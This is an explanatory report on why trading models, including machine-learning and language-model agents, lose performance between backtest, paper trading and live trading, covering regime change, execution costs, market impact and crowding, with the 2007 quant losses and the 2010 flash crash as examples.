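Suppose the true slope fell from 0.2 to 0.1 250 trading days ago. A model trained on the last 250 days has only relevant data, and its typical error is 0.13. A model trained on 1,000 days overestimates the slope, at 0.175 on average, but its typical error, counting both bias and noise, is only 0.10. It is more accurate even though three quarters of its data is out of date. If the slope had instead changed to −0.2, the long window would give an average estimate of +0.1 and keep the strategy trading in the wrong direction. The better window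 depends on how much the market has changed, which is what the modeller is trying to estimate.

Choosing a training window is harder for complex models because they need more data. Capponi and colleagues work through a case in which the slope drifts by a fixed amount each period. Ignoring constants, a drift of 0.0001 per period gives a best window of 100 periods for a linear model and about 250 for a flexible one. A drift of 0.01 shortens the best windows to 10 and 16 periods. With so little data, the flexible model can't make use of its flexibility, and the linear model may forecast better.

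The same pattern appeared in the returns of 17 US industries. A linear model trained on the latest 64 months was compared with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all available history. In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, the linear model's forecasts were more accurate in more than half of the industries.

### Sudden jumps and unfamiliar states

Retraining can also make a system's behaviour jump when the market hasn't changed. If the modeller in the example retrains once a month on the latest 60 days, about 21 of the 60 days are new each time. The estimated slope typically moves by 0.22, more than its true value of 0.2, so the system may buy on a signal that would have made it sell the day before. With a window of 1,000 days, the typical move is only 0.013.

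Neural networks add another source of jumps, because their training starts from random numbers and two runs on the same data give different models. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, retrained their models every year and averaged five runs to reduce this effect. Their models also gained inputs as researchers published new predictors, from 193 in 2005 to 376 by the end of 2016. Each year's model could therefore make different predictions from the last because of its data, inputs or random starting point. Phasing in a new model would soften the jump but also delay the adaptation that retraining is meant to achieve.

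A model's behaviour is least predictable for inputs that were rare in training. The XGBoost system uses 52 factors, which have about 4.5 quadrillion combinations even if each factor can only be high or low. Most of these combinations never occur, but no historical dataset includes every one that could. How a model responds to an unfamiliar combination depends on its type. A linear model extrapolates, so a larger signal produces a larger position, while a decision tree produces the same output as it does for the most extreme cases in its training data.

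A reinforcement-learning policy built on a neural network gets little reward feedback on states it rarely reaches in training. Its action in such a state depends on what it learned in other states, and it may buy heavily for no market reason. The state usually includes the policy's own holdings as well as market data. A policy that learned to avoid large losing positions has little experience of getting out of one, but a sudden price gap can leave it holding one in live trading.

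### How quickly published predictors fade

The best-known evidence on how long predictive relationships last comes from stock-market research. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 published studies. For most predictors, they bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. The portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month over the periods the original studies covered. Returns were 26% lower than that average between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

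McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on overfitting and other statistical bias, since some traders may have known of a predictor before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 points to investors who learned about it from the published research. After publication, returns were lower for predictors that are cheap to trade on, and trading volume rose in the stocks involved, which supports this explanation.

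Later studies also find that roughly half of the performance disappears, but they differ on the cause. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, estimate that publication bias accounts for only 10% to 15% of the original returns. As part of their evidence, they show that 26 of 207 published predictors have returns more than six standard errors above zero, which chance can't plausibly explain. They attribute most of the decline to a real change in the market.

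Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found more evidence of overfitting than of copying by other traders. The Sharpe ratios of the published strategies they replicated fell by an average of 43% after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences in decline, with larger falls for newer strategies. Either cause could produce this pattern, because researchers may have searched harder for the newer strategies and traders may have copied them faster. Signs of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, explained another 15% of the differences. Measures of how easily other investors could exploit a strategy added almost nothing.

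*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) compared published predictors with those found by mechanically searching 29,000 accounting ratios for statistically significant returns in the same periods as the original studies. The ratios selected by the search kept 51% of their returns after those periods, while the published predictors kept 53%. Publication therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, although traders could have found many of the same ratios in the same databases.

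The timing in that study points to a real change in the market. Chen and colleagues identified the 20 types of ratio with the strongest results from 1963 to 1980. On average, the returns from these ratios didn't decline between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as before 1981. Overfitting probably explains some of the fade in published predictors, but here it would have caused a drop right after 1980, so it can't easily explain one that came more than 20 years later.

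Chicago Booth's *Market Beating Stock Strategies Don't Last* describes how Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel looked for patterns in past stock prices using only the data available at each date. They found that momentum was already visible in the 1960s, decades before a 1993 paper popularized it, and had mostly disappeared by 2008. Long-term reversal, the tendency of past losers to overtake past winners, weakened after 1985 but sometimes strengthened again, so a model that dropped it permanently would have missed those recoveries.

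Someone about to trade on a predictor can reasonably start by assuming that it will earn about half of what the original study reported. That initial discount is enough if the shortfall comes from overfitting, but it should grow over time if other traders are competing the profit away. These studies cover stock portfolios that trade monthly or less often, so the figures may not apply to strategies that trade within the day.

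### Machine-learning strategies after the backtest

Machine-learning strategies, which combine many predictors, also lose much of their apparent performance under realistic conditions. Azevedo and colleagues tested nine strategies on US stocks, first in a typical backtest and then with three corrections. The average Sharpe ratio fell by about 57%. Using only predictors that researchers had published at the time accounted for 26%, trading costs for 15%, and leaving out the years before 2005 for 11%, so only part of the fall comes from changes in the market. The best strategy, which used an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences of data), lost 23%, while the worst, a simpler neural network, lost 92%.

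In *Trading with the Devil* (2025), the Sharpe ratios of strategies built on TimesFM, a large pre-trained forecasting model, fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The paper attributes this to wider use of such models. But the decline didn't speed up when either version of TimesFM came out, so the evidence for that explanation is weak.

*AlphaAgent* (2025) tracked standard factors in the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares. The correlation between factor values and later returns started at 0.022 to 0.036 and fell to nearly zero over five years. The correlation for factors from the paper's own system stayed at about 0.02, but the system's developers ran the comparison.

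*AlphaCrafter* (Yuan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a system in which several language-model agents find factors, choose among them and trade with other methods on Chinese and US shares. The training data ended in December 2022, and the backtest ran from January 2024 to February 2026. The researchers call the last phase, from March to June 2026, live trading, but it was paper trading through a brokerage. The table gives Sharpe ratios for some of the methods. LightGBM is similar to XGBoost, and the Transformer is the type of network behind language models.

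| Method | Chinese shares, backtest | Chinese shares, paper trading | US shares, backtest | US shares, paper trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.43 | 0.35 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | 1.19 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| LightGBM | 1.22 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| XGBoost | 1.24 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| AlphaCrafter with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.60 |

Yuan and colleagues blame overfitting and changing regimes for the decline of the LSTM and similar models, but their paper trading was too short to confirm this. It lasted 69 days in China and 73 in the US, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.9. The largest fall in Sharpe ratio in the table, 1.5 for the Transformer in China, is smaller than that.

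Every method AlphaCrafter's developers tested did worse in paper trading of Chinese shares than in the backtest. These included two simple trading rules with no machine learning, so the period may have been difficult. On US shares, the neural networks for sequences (LSTM and Transformer) declined, while the decision-tree models (LightGBM and XGBoost) improved. Such neural networks may go out of date faster than decision trees, but the LSTM held up best in the much longer test by Azevedo and colleagues. AlphaCrafter's own result deserves extra caution because its developers ran the comparison.

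### Detecting new regimes and adapting to them

A system that detected a new regime quickly could switch models or reduce its positions. Some detectors monitor the inputs, and others monitor the model's errors. Changes in the inputs are much easier to detect. In the one-signal example, 60 days of data are enough to estimate the signal's variance to within about 18%, so a doubling would be clear. The slope estimated from the same 60 days has a standard error of 0.26, which is too large to reveal a fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

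Testing a detector is also difficult, because nobody knows exactly when a real market changed regime. *ProteuS* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Cervantes and Quintana, 2025) therefore simulates price series with known change dates. It fits statistical models to four funds, which hold US shares, preferred shares, property and foreign bonds, and switches between the models every 5,000 steps. Each switch takes either 100 or 1,000 steps. Data from the different regimes overlap heavily, so it is hard to tell from the data alone which regime is in force, even though the change dates are known. The simulation also leaves out crises, because each model was fitted to 1,000 five-minute prices from January 2020, about 13 trading days, before that year's crash.

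A model can recognise a change in market regime and still forecast returns badly. Capponi and colleagues tested a regime-switching model, which assumes that the market moves between two hidden states and fits a separate linear relation to each. Its states tracked the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility, so the model had detected real changes in the market. But over the full test, its forecasts were worse than always predicting a return of zero.

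Their own method, called ATOMS, doesn't try to date regime changes. Each month it works as follows.

1. Train linear models and random forests with various settings, on windows ranging from one month to the full history.
2. Compare two of the models on days held back from training. The comparison can look back over a short or a long period.
3. Choose the look-back period by balancing noise against outdated data. If a long period and a shorter one disagree by more than noise can explain, the method counts this as a sign that the older data is out of date.
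4. Repeat the comparisons as a knockout tournament until one model is left, and use it for that month's forecasts.

The next table compares ATOMS with versions that used a fixed look-back period. It shows R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecasts explained. A forecast of zero has an R² of 0, so a negative R² means the forecasts did worse than that.

| Method | January 1990 to November 2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
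|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

A different fixed period did best in each recession, so a rule such as "use only recent data in a crisis" would have failed in 2008. ATOMS beat the best fixed period each time, but only by 0.002 in the last two recessions. Over the whole test, it raised the monthly Sharpe ratio of a simple portfolio from 0.30 to 0.33. This gain is modest, and the data ends in 2016. The large advantage in 1990 comes from only five months. The regime-switching model did especially badly then, probably because it had less than three years of data to learn how 129 inputs worked in each of two states.

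AlphaCrafter retests its factors every 90 days and drops those that no longer predict returns. A language model also reads current market data, describes the market regime and rejects factors that seem unsuitable. In a check over 50 trading cycles, its descriptions of trend and volatility mostly matched measurements from the previous 20 to 60 days. This shows that the model can describe the recent market, which is easier than spotting a change early.

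Yuan and colleagues also ran the backtest without the selection stage, weighting every factor equally. The Sharpe ratio fell from 1.67 to 1.39 on Chinese shares and from 1.34 to 1.14 on US shares. But besides using a language model, that stage ranks factors by how well they predicted returns over the previous ten days. The experiment removed both parts, so the benefit may have come entirely from the ranking, which doesn't need a language model.

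## What happens between a model's decision and the executed order

A trade can lose money even when the model's forecast is right. The forecast starts from the price at the moment of decision, but the system buys a little later, often at a worse price, and pays fees. It may also get only part of the quantity it ordered.

### The path of an order

Most exchanges match trades through an order book, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders at each price. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the difference is the spread.

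1. The system decides to buy, using the latest prices it has received. A simple backtest treats this as the purchase price.
2. Time passes while the software builds the order and the network carries it to the exchange. The price can move in the meantime.
3. The order is one of two types. A taker order trades at once with orders already in the book, so a buyer pays the ask. A maker order joins the queue at a chosen price and waits for a seller.
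4. The exchange matches the order with the available quantity. If sellers offer only 200 shares at the ask, a taker order for 1,000 uses those up and continues at higher prices.
5. Part of the order may remain unfilled, for example because the price has risen above the buyer's limit. The system must then pay more, wait or give up on the rest.
6. The exchange and the broker charge fees, which are usually higher for takers than for makers.
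7. Other traders react to the buying, so the price tends to rise before a large order is complete.

Maker orders avoid the spread and carry lower fees, but they may not fill. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, tested them with real money on Binance's main Bitcoin futures contract. For a week in February 2024, they kept a minimum-size buy order at the bid and a sell order at the ask, without a trading signal, and cancelled an order only when the price moved away from it. Of 232,897 orders, 127,051 (55%) filled. The fill rate was as low as 30% for orders at the back of a long queue when the queue on the other side of the book was short, and above 90% when the lengths were reversed.

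The orders most likely to fill also tended to be bad trades. When the price falls below the bid, every buy order waiting there fills, and the asset is already worth less than the system paid. If the price rises first, the order stays unfilled and the system misses the gain. A backtest that fills every maker order therefore includes winning trades that the live system would not have made.

Taker orders avoid this problem but cost more. At Binance's best rates, takers paid 1.5 basis points and makers received 0.5. Albers and colleagues found that common maker and taker strategies were both highly unprofitable.

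Other traders' past orders are a poor guide to how often a system's own orders would fill. With queues of equal length, about 50% of the orders in the experiment filled. Albers and colleagues compare this with an estimate of under 2% from other traders' orders, which those traders placed and cancelled for reasons outsiders can't see.

An unfilled order can also cost more than buying immediately if the trader waits for a better price, fails to get it and then has to buy at a worse one. *Interpretable ML for High-Frequency Execution* (2023) calls this the clean-up cost. High volatility makes a fill more likely but raises the clean-up cost.

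### Implementation shortfall

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, introduced a measure that covers the whole path. It is the difference between the performance of a paper portfolio, which trades at the decision price at no cost, and that of the real one. *Effective Trade Execution* (2012) gives a formula that, for a purchase, amounts to:

shortfall = Σ xⱼ × (pⱼ − P₀) + (X − Σ xⱼ) × (P₁ − P₀) + fees

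Here X is the number of shares wanted, xⱼ is the number bought at price pⱼ, P₀ is the price at the decision and P₁ is the price at the end. The first term is the extra cost of the shares bought. The second is the opportunity cost of the shares the system did not buy.

Suppose a system decides to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00. It buys 600 at $50.05 and 200 at $50.10, but the price jumps to $50.40 before the system can buy the rest. The extra cost of the 800 shares it bought is 600 × $0.05 + 200 × $0.10 = $50, and the opportunity cost of the 200 it didn't buy is 200 × $0.40 = $80. With $8 in fees, the shortfall is $138, or 27.6 basis points of the intended $50,000. An analyst who looked only at the completed purchases would find a cost of $58 on $40,000, or 14.5 basis points.

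The measured cost of a trade also depends on the starting price. *Same Book, Different Fills* (2026) uses the midpoint between bid and ask when the order arrives. This suits comparisons of execution algorithms, but it leaves out any price movement between the decision and the order's arrival. That movement could be a large part of the cost for an LLM trading agent that takes several minutes to produce an order. *Effective Trade Execution* also describes a version of the formula that shows the cost of delay separately.

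### The square-root rule for market impact

Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and execute them over minutes or days. The price still moves against them, on average by an amount close to:

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the total order size, V is the market's daily trading volume, σ is daily volatility and Y is a constant near 1. If buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 10 basis points, buying 4% raises it by 20. The cost per share doubles, and because there are four times as many shares, the total cost is eight times as high.

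The most complete evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024). In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, they used records of every trading account for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent separately for 2,299 combinations of stock and period. The average was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. The estimates varied by about as much as measurement noise alone would produce.

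*A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin* (Donier and Bonart, 2014) also confirmed the rule in a very different market, the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, which had fees of 0.6% and few professional market makers.

The constant Y is less certain than the square root. Sato and Kanazawa found an average Y of 0.84 across stocks but 1.50 across individual traders. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated 0.69 for Apple shares from 178 days of anonymous data. In anonymous data, several traders' orders can appear as one, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.34.

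The rule works best for medium-sized orders. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that it holds fairly well for orders between 0.1% and 10% of trading volume. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that the impact of small orders is closer to proportional to their size. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the rule holds only if the order executes neither too fast nor too slowly.

### How a gain of 20 basis points becomes a loss

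Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a stock will rise by 20 basis points. The stock trades $100 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2%, or 200 basis points. The system buys, waits for the rise and sells. Each of the two trades costs 1 basis point in fees, 1.5 for half the spread and 1.5 for price movement during the delay. The total is 8 basis points, which leaves 12 to cover market impact.

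With Y at 0.84, an order for $1 million, or 1% of daily volume, moves the price by 0.84 × 200 × √0.01 = 16.8 basis points by the time it is complete. The first shares cost less than the last, so the average cost is about two thirds of this, or 11.2 basis points. Buying and then selling costs 22.4 basis points in total if the purchase's impact fades before the sale.

| Order size | Fees (basis points) | Spread and delay | Impact | Profit or loss (basis points) | Profit or loss (dollars) |
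|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2 | 6 | 7.1 | 4.9 | $49 |
| $300,000 | 2 | 6 | 12.3 | −0.3 | −$8 |
| $1 million | 2 | 6 | 22.4 | −10.4 | −$1,040 |
| $10 million | 2 | 6 | 70.8 | −58.8 | −$58,800 |

The forecast is equally good in every row, but the trade earns at most about $51, with an order of about $128,000, and only breaks even with an order of about $287,000. A backtest that charged only fees would show a profit of 18 basis points at any size. The trade's profit also depends heavily on Y. With Vasaikar's lower estimate of 0.34, the $1 million order would earn 2.9 basis points instead of losing 10.4.

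A small live trial gives a good estimate of fees and the spread but not of the price impact of a full-size order. In this example, the impact per dollar is ten times as high for a $10 million order as for a $100,000 trial.

### What simulations leave out

Paper trading has some of the same gaps as a backtest. The simulator described in Alpaca's *Paper Trading*, the broker's own guide, ignores market impact, slippage caused by delay and an order's position in the queue. It also doesn't check an order's size against the quantity on offer, so the $10 million order in the example could fill at the ask. Interactive Brokers' *Paper Trading Account* (2021) describes a simulator that fills orders only from the best prices in the book. Alpaca's simulator can also understate live returns, because it leaves out dividends and doesn't fill orders at better prices than quoted.

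Execution assumptions can also change which strategy looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran 12 strategies on the same simulated market prices under six sets of assumptions. Language models supplied the signals for five of the strategies, and the other seven used conventional rules. For a purchase, the price was:

price paid = closing price × (1 + s/2 + 0.0002 + κ × q/V + 0.1 × v)

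Here s is the spread, q is the quantity filled, V is the market's volume in that period, κ sets the strength of the impact and v is the period's price range divided by its closing price. In the most favourable setting, orders filled completely and without delay, with no spread or impact. The default setting added impact, a one-period delay and a limit of 5% of the market's volume.

In calm markets, the strategies' rankings by Sharpe ratio under these two settings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In volatile markets, the correlation was only 0.21. The top five strategies in volatile markets were all conventional under the favourable setting, whereas four of the top five under the default setting used language models.

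This large change comes from a very small test, with two assets and 12 decisions per run, and the 95% intervals for the two correlations overlap. With ten assets, the correlation in volatile markets was 0.85. On real prices, Xue tested only the conventional strategies, and the correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Execution assumptions therefore matter most when a contest is short and the leaders' results are close.

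Subtracting an estimated cost from each strategy's result afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In Xue's experiment, a strategy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in how far its rank moved. Xu and colleagues also recommend rerunning the test when delay or limited capital would change later trades. They point out that running a language model is a trading cost too, and that its effect on returns depends on the capital involved. Spending $1 to generate a decision reduces the return on a $10,000 position by 1 basis point, but has almost no effect on the return on a $10 million position.

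*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested the effect of a longer delay in a simulation. The share of orders filled fell from 87.6% to 72.2%, and the return from 42.3% to 33.0%.

### From a backtest to a new market

The cryptocurrency test by Yu and colleagues included trading on a real exchange. Of the 32 methods in the 2025 backtest, 14 went on to paper trading and four to live trading. All of them used taker orders. Buying and selling a coin cost 0.20% in fees, which alone would have erased the 20-basis-point gain in the example above.

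In the 2025 backtest, 23 of the 24 machine-learning methods made money, returning up to 72%. The other eight methods, which used reinforcement learning or language models, all lost money. The researchers then chose eight machine-learning methods and six of the others for paper trading, mostly those with better backtest results. They also ran a second backtest covering the same months as the paper trading. The table shows median returns for these 14 methods, with the middle column taken from the individual results.

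| Group | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–September 2026 | Paper trading, June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning methods | 36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods | −29.9% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Holding Bitcoin | −7.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

The two groups changed places even in the middle column, where no order went to an exchange, so execution can't be the main cause of the reversal. Choosing methods for their high backtested returns makes some decline likely, but it doesn't explain why the other group improved. A change in the market is the more likely reason. Bitcoin's rise may have helped the second group, which could bet only on rising prices, but the machine-learning methods had the same limit and most of them still lost money.

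Differences in settings explain part of the improvement. DeepSeek and Qwen used 10x leverage in the 2025 backtest but only 2x in paper trading, where the software also capped each position at 15% of the account. Without these two, the median of the other group still rose from −18.0% to 11.1%, so the reversal doesn't depend on them. The table uses the researchers' figure of −29.9%, but their individual results give −30.9%.

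The second group's paper profits were also less impressive beside the market, which rose much more. Only three of the 14 methods beat Bitcoin: the reinforcement-learning method MacroHFT (38.1%), Qwen (37.8%) and the LSTM (34.1%).

### Backtest and paper trading over the same months

The last two columns of the table cover the same period, so they differ mainly in that one uses a simulated price and the other uses the exchange's practice environment. Of the 14 methods, 10 did better in paper trading, although returns there should have been lower if the backtest simply left out some costs. This could be luck, since a fair coin gives at least ten heads in 14 tosses about 9% of the time, but it is hard to reconcile with a large hidden cost in paper trading.

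The median difference was small, at 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The mean was 6.25 points, largely because Qwen earned 26 points more in paper trading. Its volatility was also nearly twice as high there (39% compared with 21%), so larger or longer-held positions may explain more of its extra return than better prices do.

Delay explained almost none of the variation in the size of the methods' gaps in returns. The average time from decision to execution was 19 seconds for the machine-learning methods, 187 seconds for the three simpler language-model methods and 523 seconds for the agents FinMem and FinAgent, but the correlation between a method's delay and the size of its gap was only about 0.05. The difference between intended and executed prices was four to five times as large for the methods that used language models as for the machine-learning methods, and its correlation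 with the size of the gap was −0.15. These estimates are rough because they come from just 14 methods, and the 95% interval for the delay correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6.

Delay may have mattered so little because DeepSeek and Qwen made at most one decision every four hours, so a delay of a minute or two used up little of the period they were trying to forecast. A late order loses money on average only if the price tends to move in the forecast direction during the delay. Otherwise, the system gets a better price about as often as a worse one. A delay of a minute or two would ruin a strategy that trades on price movements lasting a few seconds.

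### Four weeks with real money

On 24 August 2026, the team began live trading with the four models with the highest alpha. TRA is a neural network that switches between several predictors as market patterns change. The table shows returns from then until 21 September.

| Method | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
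| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| Qwen | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |
| Median of the four methods | −2.93% | −0.07% | −0.56% |

Bitcoin gained 11.63% over the same four weeks. None of the methods matched that in the backtest, in paper trading or in live trading, so trading with real money did not cause most of the shortfall. The two paper-trading results for the LSTM imply that it had gained about 35% before 24 August, compared with about 17% for Bitcoin. After that, the LSTM lost money even in simulation. Part of its early lead was probably luck, as in other short contests.

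Three of the four methods returned 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points less in live trading than in paper trading, while the LSTM did slightly better. Paper trading was a somewhat better guide to live returns than the backtest, with an average error of 2.9 points compared with 3.2, although the backtest was closer for Qwen.

In live trading, the average difference between intended and executed prices was about six times as large as in paper trading, and it rose at least fourfold for every method. The average delay rose only from 39 to 47 seconds, so slower execution can't account for this. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger differences in price and order size may explain the remaining gap between paper and live returns.

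The individual results don't fit that explanation well. The LSTM had the largest price differences in live trading but almost the same return as in paper trading. Qwen had the smallest price differences and lost the most compared with its paper account. The price measure also appears to count better and worse prices alike, so a large value may not mean a large cost.

Qwen's two accounts may also have diverged because its prompt included the account's current positions and up to five recent decisions, so one different answer or fill could affect every later trade. Xue's experiment is consistent with such feedback. In volatile markets, changing the execution assumptions altered the rankings more when the language model could make new decisions than when Xue replayed its original ones, although random variation in the model's answers may also have contributed.

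The live test covered four methods for four weeks on one exchange. At Qwen's live volatility of 32% a year, a four-week return has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so Qwen's 8-point shortfall against Bitcoin could easily be chance. The comparison between paper and live trading is less noisy because both accounts faced the same market, but at least three of the four methods would do worse live by luck alone about 31% of the time. The ten coins were among the largest and most widely traded, and larger orders or less liquid coins would probably widen the gap between paper and live results, because market impact grows with an order's share of trading volume.

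## How trading models affect each other and the market

In a backtest, prices stay as recorded however much the model buys or sells. In live trading, a model's orders move prices, and so do the orders of other firms' models. A firm can estimate the impact of its own trades, but it usually can't see how many other firms hold the same positions or what would make them sell.

Positions overlap because modellers buy the same data, read the same research and use similar methods. Traders call this crowding. It can improve a strategy's results at first, because new buyers raise the price of shares earlier buyers already hold. The better results attract more money, and a model retrained on recent prices learns partly from movements it and its rivals caused. The process can reverse when one large holder sells.

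### How one fund's sale forces another to sell

Suppose Fund A and Fund B each have $100 million of capital and use borrowed money to hold $500 million of the same shares. Each has a leverage limit of 5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%.

1. Fund A loses money in an unrelated market and needs cash. It sells all its shares, and the price falls by 5%.
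2. Fund B's shares are now worth $475 million. The loss of $25 million leaves it with $75 million of capital and a leverage of 6.3.
3. The limit allows Fund B to hold only 5 × $75 million = $375 million, so it sells $100 million of shares. The price falls by another 1%.
4. That fall costs Fund B $3.75 million on its remaining shares and puts it over the limit again. It sells another $15 million, then about $2 million, and the selling dies out.

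Fund B ends up with about $71 million, a loss of 29%, even if its forecasts were right. Its model may well have recommended buying more as the price fell, while its risk limit forced the fund to sell.

Each forced sale here is about 15% of the one before. That ratio is roughly:

(leverage limit − 1) × value of the remaining holdings × price fall per dollar sold

With one Fund B, the ratio is 4 × $375 million × 1% per $100 million = 0.15. With ten funds like B, the holdings total $3.75 billion and the ratio is 1.5, so each round of selling is larger than the last. The ten funds would sell $1 billion in the first round and $1.5 billion in the second, by which time each would have lost over 90% of its capital. Outside buyers would probably step in before then, but Fund B cannot count on them. It also cannot calculate the ratio, because it doesn't know the other funds' holdings or limits.

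Many quantitative funds are market-neutral, which means they buy some shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements roughly cancel out. When such a fund closes its positions, it sells the first group and buys back the second. A fund with similar positions then loses on both sides, although the market index may hardly move.

### The losses of August 2007

Something like this probably happened in August 2007. In the week of 6 August, some quantitative hedge funds that traded shares had unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, examined hedge-fund data and simulated one strategy of the kind these funds used. They proposed that the rapid sale of one or more large market-neutral portfolios had put pressure on other funds. The speed and price impact of the sale suggested that a firm with several lines of business had been forced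 to sell, possibly after a lender demanded more collateral.

Their follow-up of the same name, Khandani and Lo (2011), used data on individual transactions to date the selling more precisely. A small unwind ran from 10:45 to 11:30 on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the market's opening until 13:00 on 6 August. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital. In the two-fund example, such a withdrawal would make prices fall further for each dollar sold and so force more selling.

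The explanation fits the timing well, but it is based on simulated portfolios rather than records of who sold what. Khandani and Lo call it a hypothesis.

### Fund losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds had a slower run of losses in the summer of 2025. *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), by the index and risk-model provider MSCI, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative share funds lost 4.2% between June and late July. US shares rose by around 8% over that period, and fund managers who picked shares by studying companies had no similar losses.

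MSCI found that heavily shorted shares had done unusually well, while profitable companies and recent winners had lagged. Many quantitative strategies short the first group and buy the second. Heavily shorted shares with another risky trait, such as high volatility, rose by more than the sum of the separate effects in MSCI's risk model. A portfolio that had shorted them could therefore lose more than its risk report indicated, even if every exposure was within its limit.

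There were also signs of crowding. Shares with similar traits tend to move together when the same funds hold them. MSCI found that these correlations fell during the losses, as would happen if funds were closing shared positions. But MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, and it describes only a partial closing of positions. Funds recovered around 30% of their July losses in the last week of the month, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025).

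Another setback came a year later. The journalists Mackenzie and Cooper reported in July 2026 that, according to Goldman Sachs, quantitative funds' average return for the year had dropped from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%, a loss of about 3% in just over two weeks. Finimize's *AI Trade Unwind Hands Quant Funds Their Worst Run Since August* (2026) attributes the losses to the reversal of a crowded bet on technology shares and says the funds' leverage fell to its lowest in a year. Mackenzie and Cooper instead describe losses on bets against the most crowded parts of the market, and say that heavily indebted private investors in South Korea amplified the price swings. Falling leverage is consistent with forced selling, but these accounts do not establish whether the quantitative funds were crowding each other or were hurt by other investors' trades.

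### The flash crash of 2010

A single order can start a similar chain reaction if it is large enough and the market is already weak. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. According to its executive summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main indices were already down by more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes.

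According to passages quoted by TraderPlanet, the order at the centre of the findings came from a mutual fund group. At 2:32 p.m., the group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

This rule is sensible on an ordinary day. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, and an order's impact depends largely on its share of the volume. The rule also slows the selling when the market is quiet. Ignoring the price makes sense for a hedge, because a seller who wants to reduce risk may want to do so even more after prices have fallen. With a price limit, the group could have been left with an incomplete hedge in a falling market.

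The rule of selling 9% of trading volume fails when high volume no longer indicates willing buyers. In a panic, traders may pass the same contracts back and forth because none of them wants to hold them. If this raised trading from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm would increase its sales from 1,800 to 9,000 a minute. Its own sales also add to the volume. If other traders resold each of its contracts more than about ten times within a minute, the resulting volume alone would make it keep selling faster.

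People still disagree about how much of the crash this order caused. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers. The algorithm's defenders can also argue that a seller following a 9% rule leaves about 91% of the trading to others.

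That argument understates the algorithm's role, because many of the other trades cancelled out. A trader who buys a contract and resells it a minute later adds to the volume twice but has no lasting effect on supply, whereas the algorithm only sold. Its selling produced the largest net change in any trader's daily E-mini position so far that year. Chilton also says markets "went into shock" when the sale came. The order was probably the trigger, but a healthier market might have absorbed it.

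The evidence suggests that similar portfolios and forced sales caused the August 2007 episode. The 2010 algorithm followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so neither episode was a failure of modern AI. More accurate forecasts would not have removed either danger.

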